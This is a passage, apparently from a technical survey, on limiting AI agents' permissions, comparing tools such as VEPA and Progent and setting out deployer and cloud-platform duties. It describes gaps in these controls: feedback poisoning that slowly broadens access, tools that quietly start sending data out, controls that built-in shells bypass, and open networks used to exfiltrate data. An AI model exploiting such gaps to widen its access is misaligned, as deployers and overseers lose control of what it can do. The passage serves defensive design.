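
The fixed checks in step 2 appear to be the most important safeguard. In a separate comparison, removing them lowered F1 by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement in step 4 lowered it by 0.03. These results suggest that a language model can usefully propose rules if other software checks them.

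However, the F1 scores in the table cover only actions for which VEPA had an active rule. By the end of the separate tests on each benchmark, VEPA had active rules for between 80% and 89% of actions, and a company would need another method for the rest. The benchmarks also label actions by whether they are safe, not whether a task needs them, so an agent could read a harmless file it doesn't need without breaking any rule. Unlike Progent, VEPA can activate a more permissive rule without anyone's approval, so an attacker who could influence the feedback might gradually broaden the agent's access.

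### Changes that leave the policy untouched

A policy can become broader without anyone editing it, as when AWS adds an operation that matches a wildcard in the policy. Progent's solver wouldn't catch this, because it compares the current policy with a proposed one, and here no one has proposed a change. A company that uses wildcards should therefore regularly check its policies against the provider's list of operations.

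A tool can also change its behaviour while keeping the same name and arguments. Zhou and Zhang's example is a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service. In elastic least privilege, this tool would need a new label as an outside channel, or the ceiling would allow combinations it was meant to forbid. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing each new version's code, documentation and network traffic with the previous version's, and reviewing existing grants if the tool now sends data somewhere new.

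Classifiers go out of date too. Noyan's small model learned to choose among 15 permissions, so it could not grant a sixteenth without retraining. Retraining is quick, but someone would first have to label example tasks that needed the new permission. Adding a permission is easier with a general model such as Claude Haiku, which can take an updated list in its prompt. It would still need retesting, since the new permission might overlap with an old one. Changing the agent's own model also calls for new tests, as Abaev and colleagues found when they switched to a smaller one.

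Letting an agent's leases expire isn't enough to retire it, because its baseline doesn't expire and its envelope lets it request new leases. The company has to remove both, along with any scheduled jobs that start the agent, credentials it shares with others and access it has passed to helpers. When an agent changes owner, the system has to start sending its questions to the new owner. If they still go to someone who has left, nobody will answer them, and the agent may lose access it needs.

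### What deployers and cloud platforms have to do

No single company controls everything that affects an agent's permissions. The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, knows what the agent is for, so it should fit the agent's permissions to that work and require new authorisation for anything outside them. It should also limit the agent's access to the machine it runs on and recheck the agent's credentials when the underlying model changes. The cloud platform should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network.

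| Responsibility | What current tools offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer: fit permissions to the work | Noyan's classifier and PRISM choose access for each task | Both make mistakes and need new data as the work changes |
| Deployer: require new authorisation | Progent detects every broader policy | Users may approve requests without reading them |
| Deployer: check again after a model change | VEPA can correct rules after feedback | It reacts only after the new model has made mistakes |
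| Deployer and cloud platform: isolate the agent | A sandbox can restrict files and network access | Someone has to configure it for each new capability |

Isolation matters because the other controls work only on requests that pass through them. Shi and colleagues offer a version of Progent that a company can install between an agent and its outside tools without changing the agent's code. This version can't control tools built into the agent, such as a shell that runs on the same machine. The company can restrict those tools by using the version of Progent that developers build into the agent, or by running the agent in a sandbox.

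Sandboxes are hard to keep current for the same reason permissions are. Anthropic describes them as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability must be configured and any access to the network or host machine weakens the isolation. For example, a coding agent that needs to download a library must be able to reach the site that hosts it. If the deployer opens the whole network to save time, an attacker can use that access to send data out.
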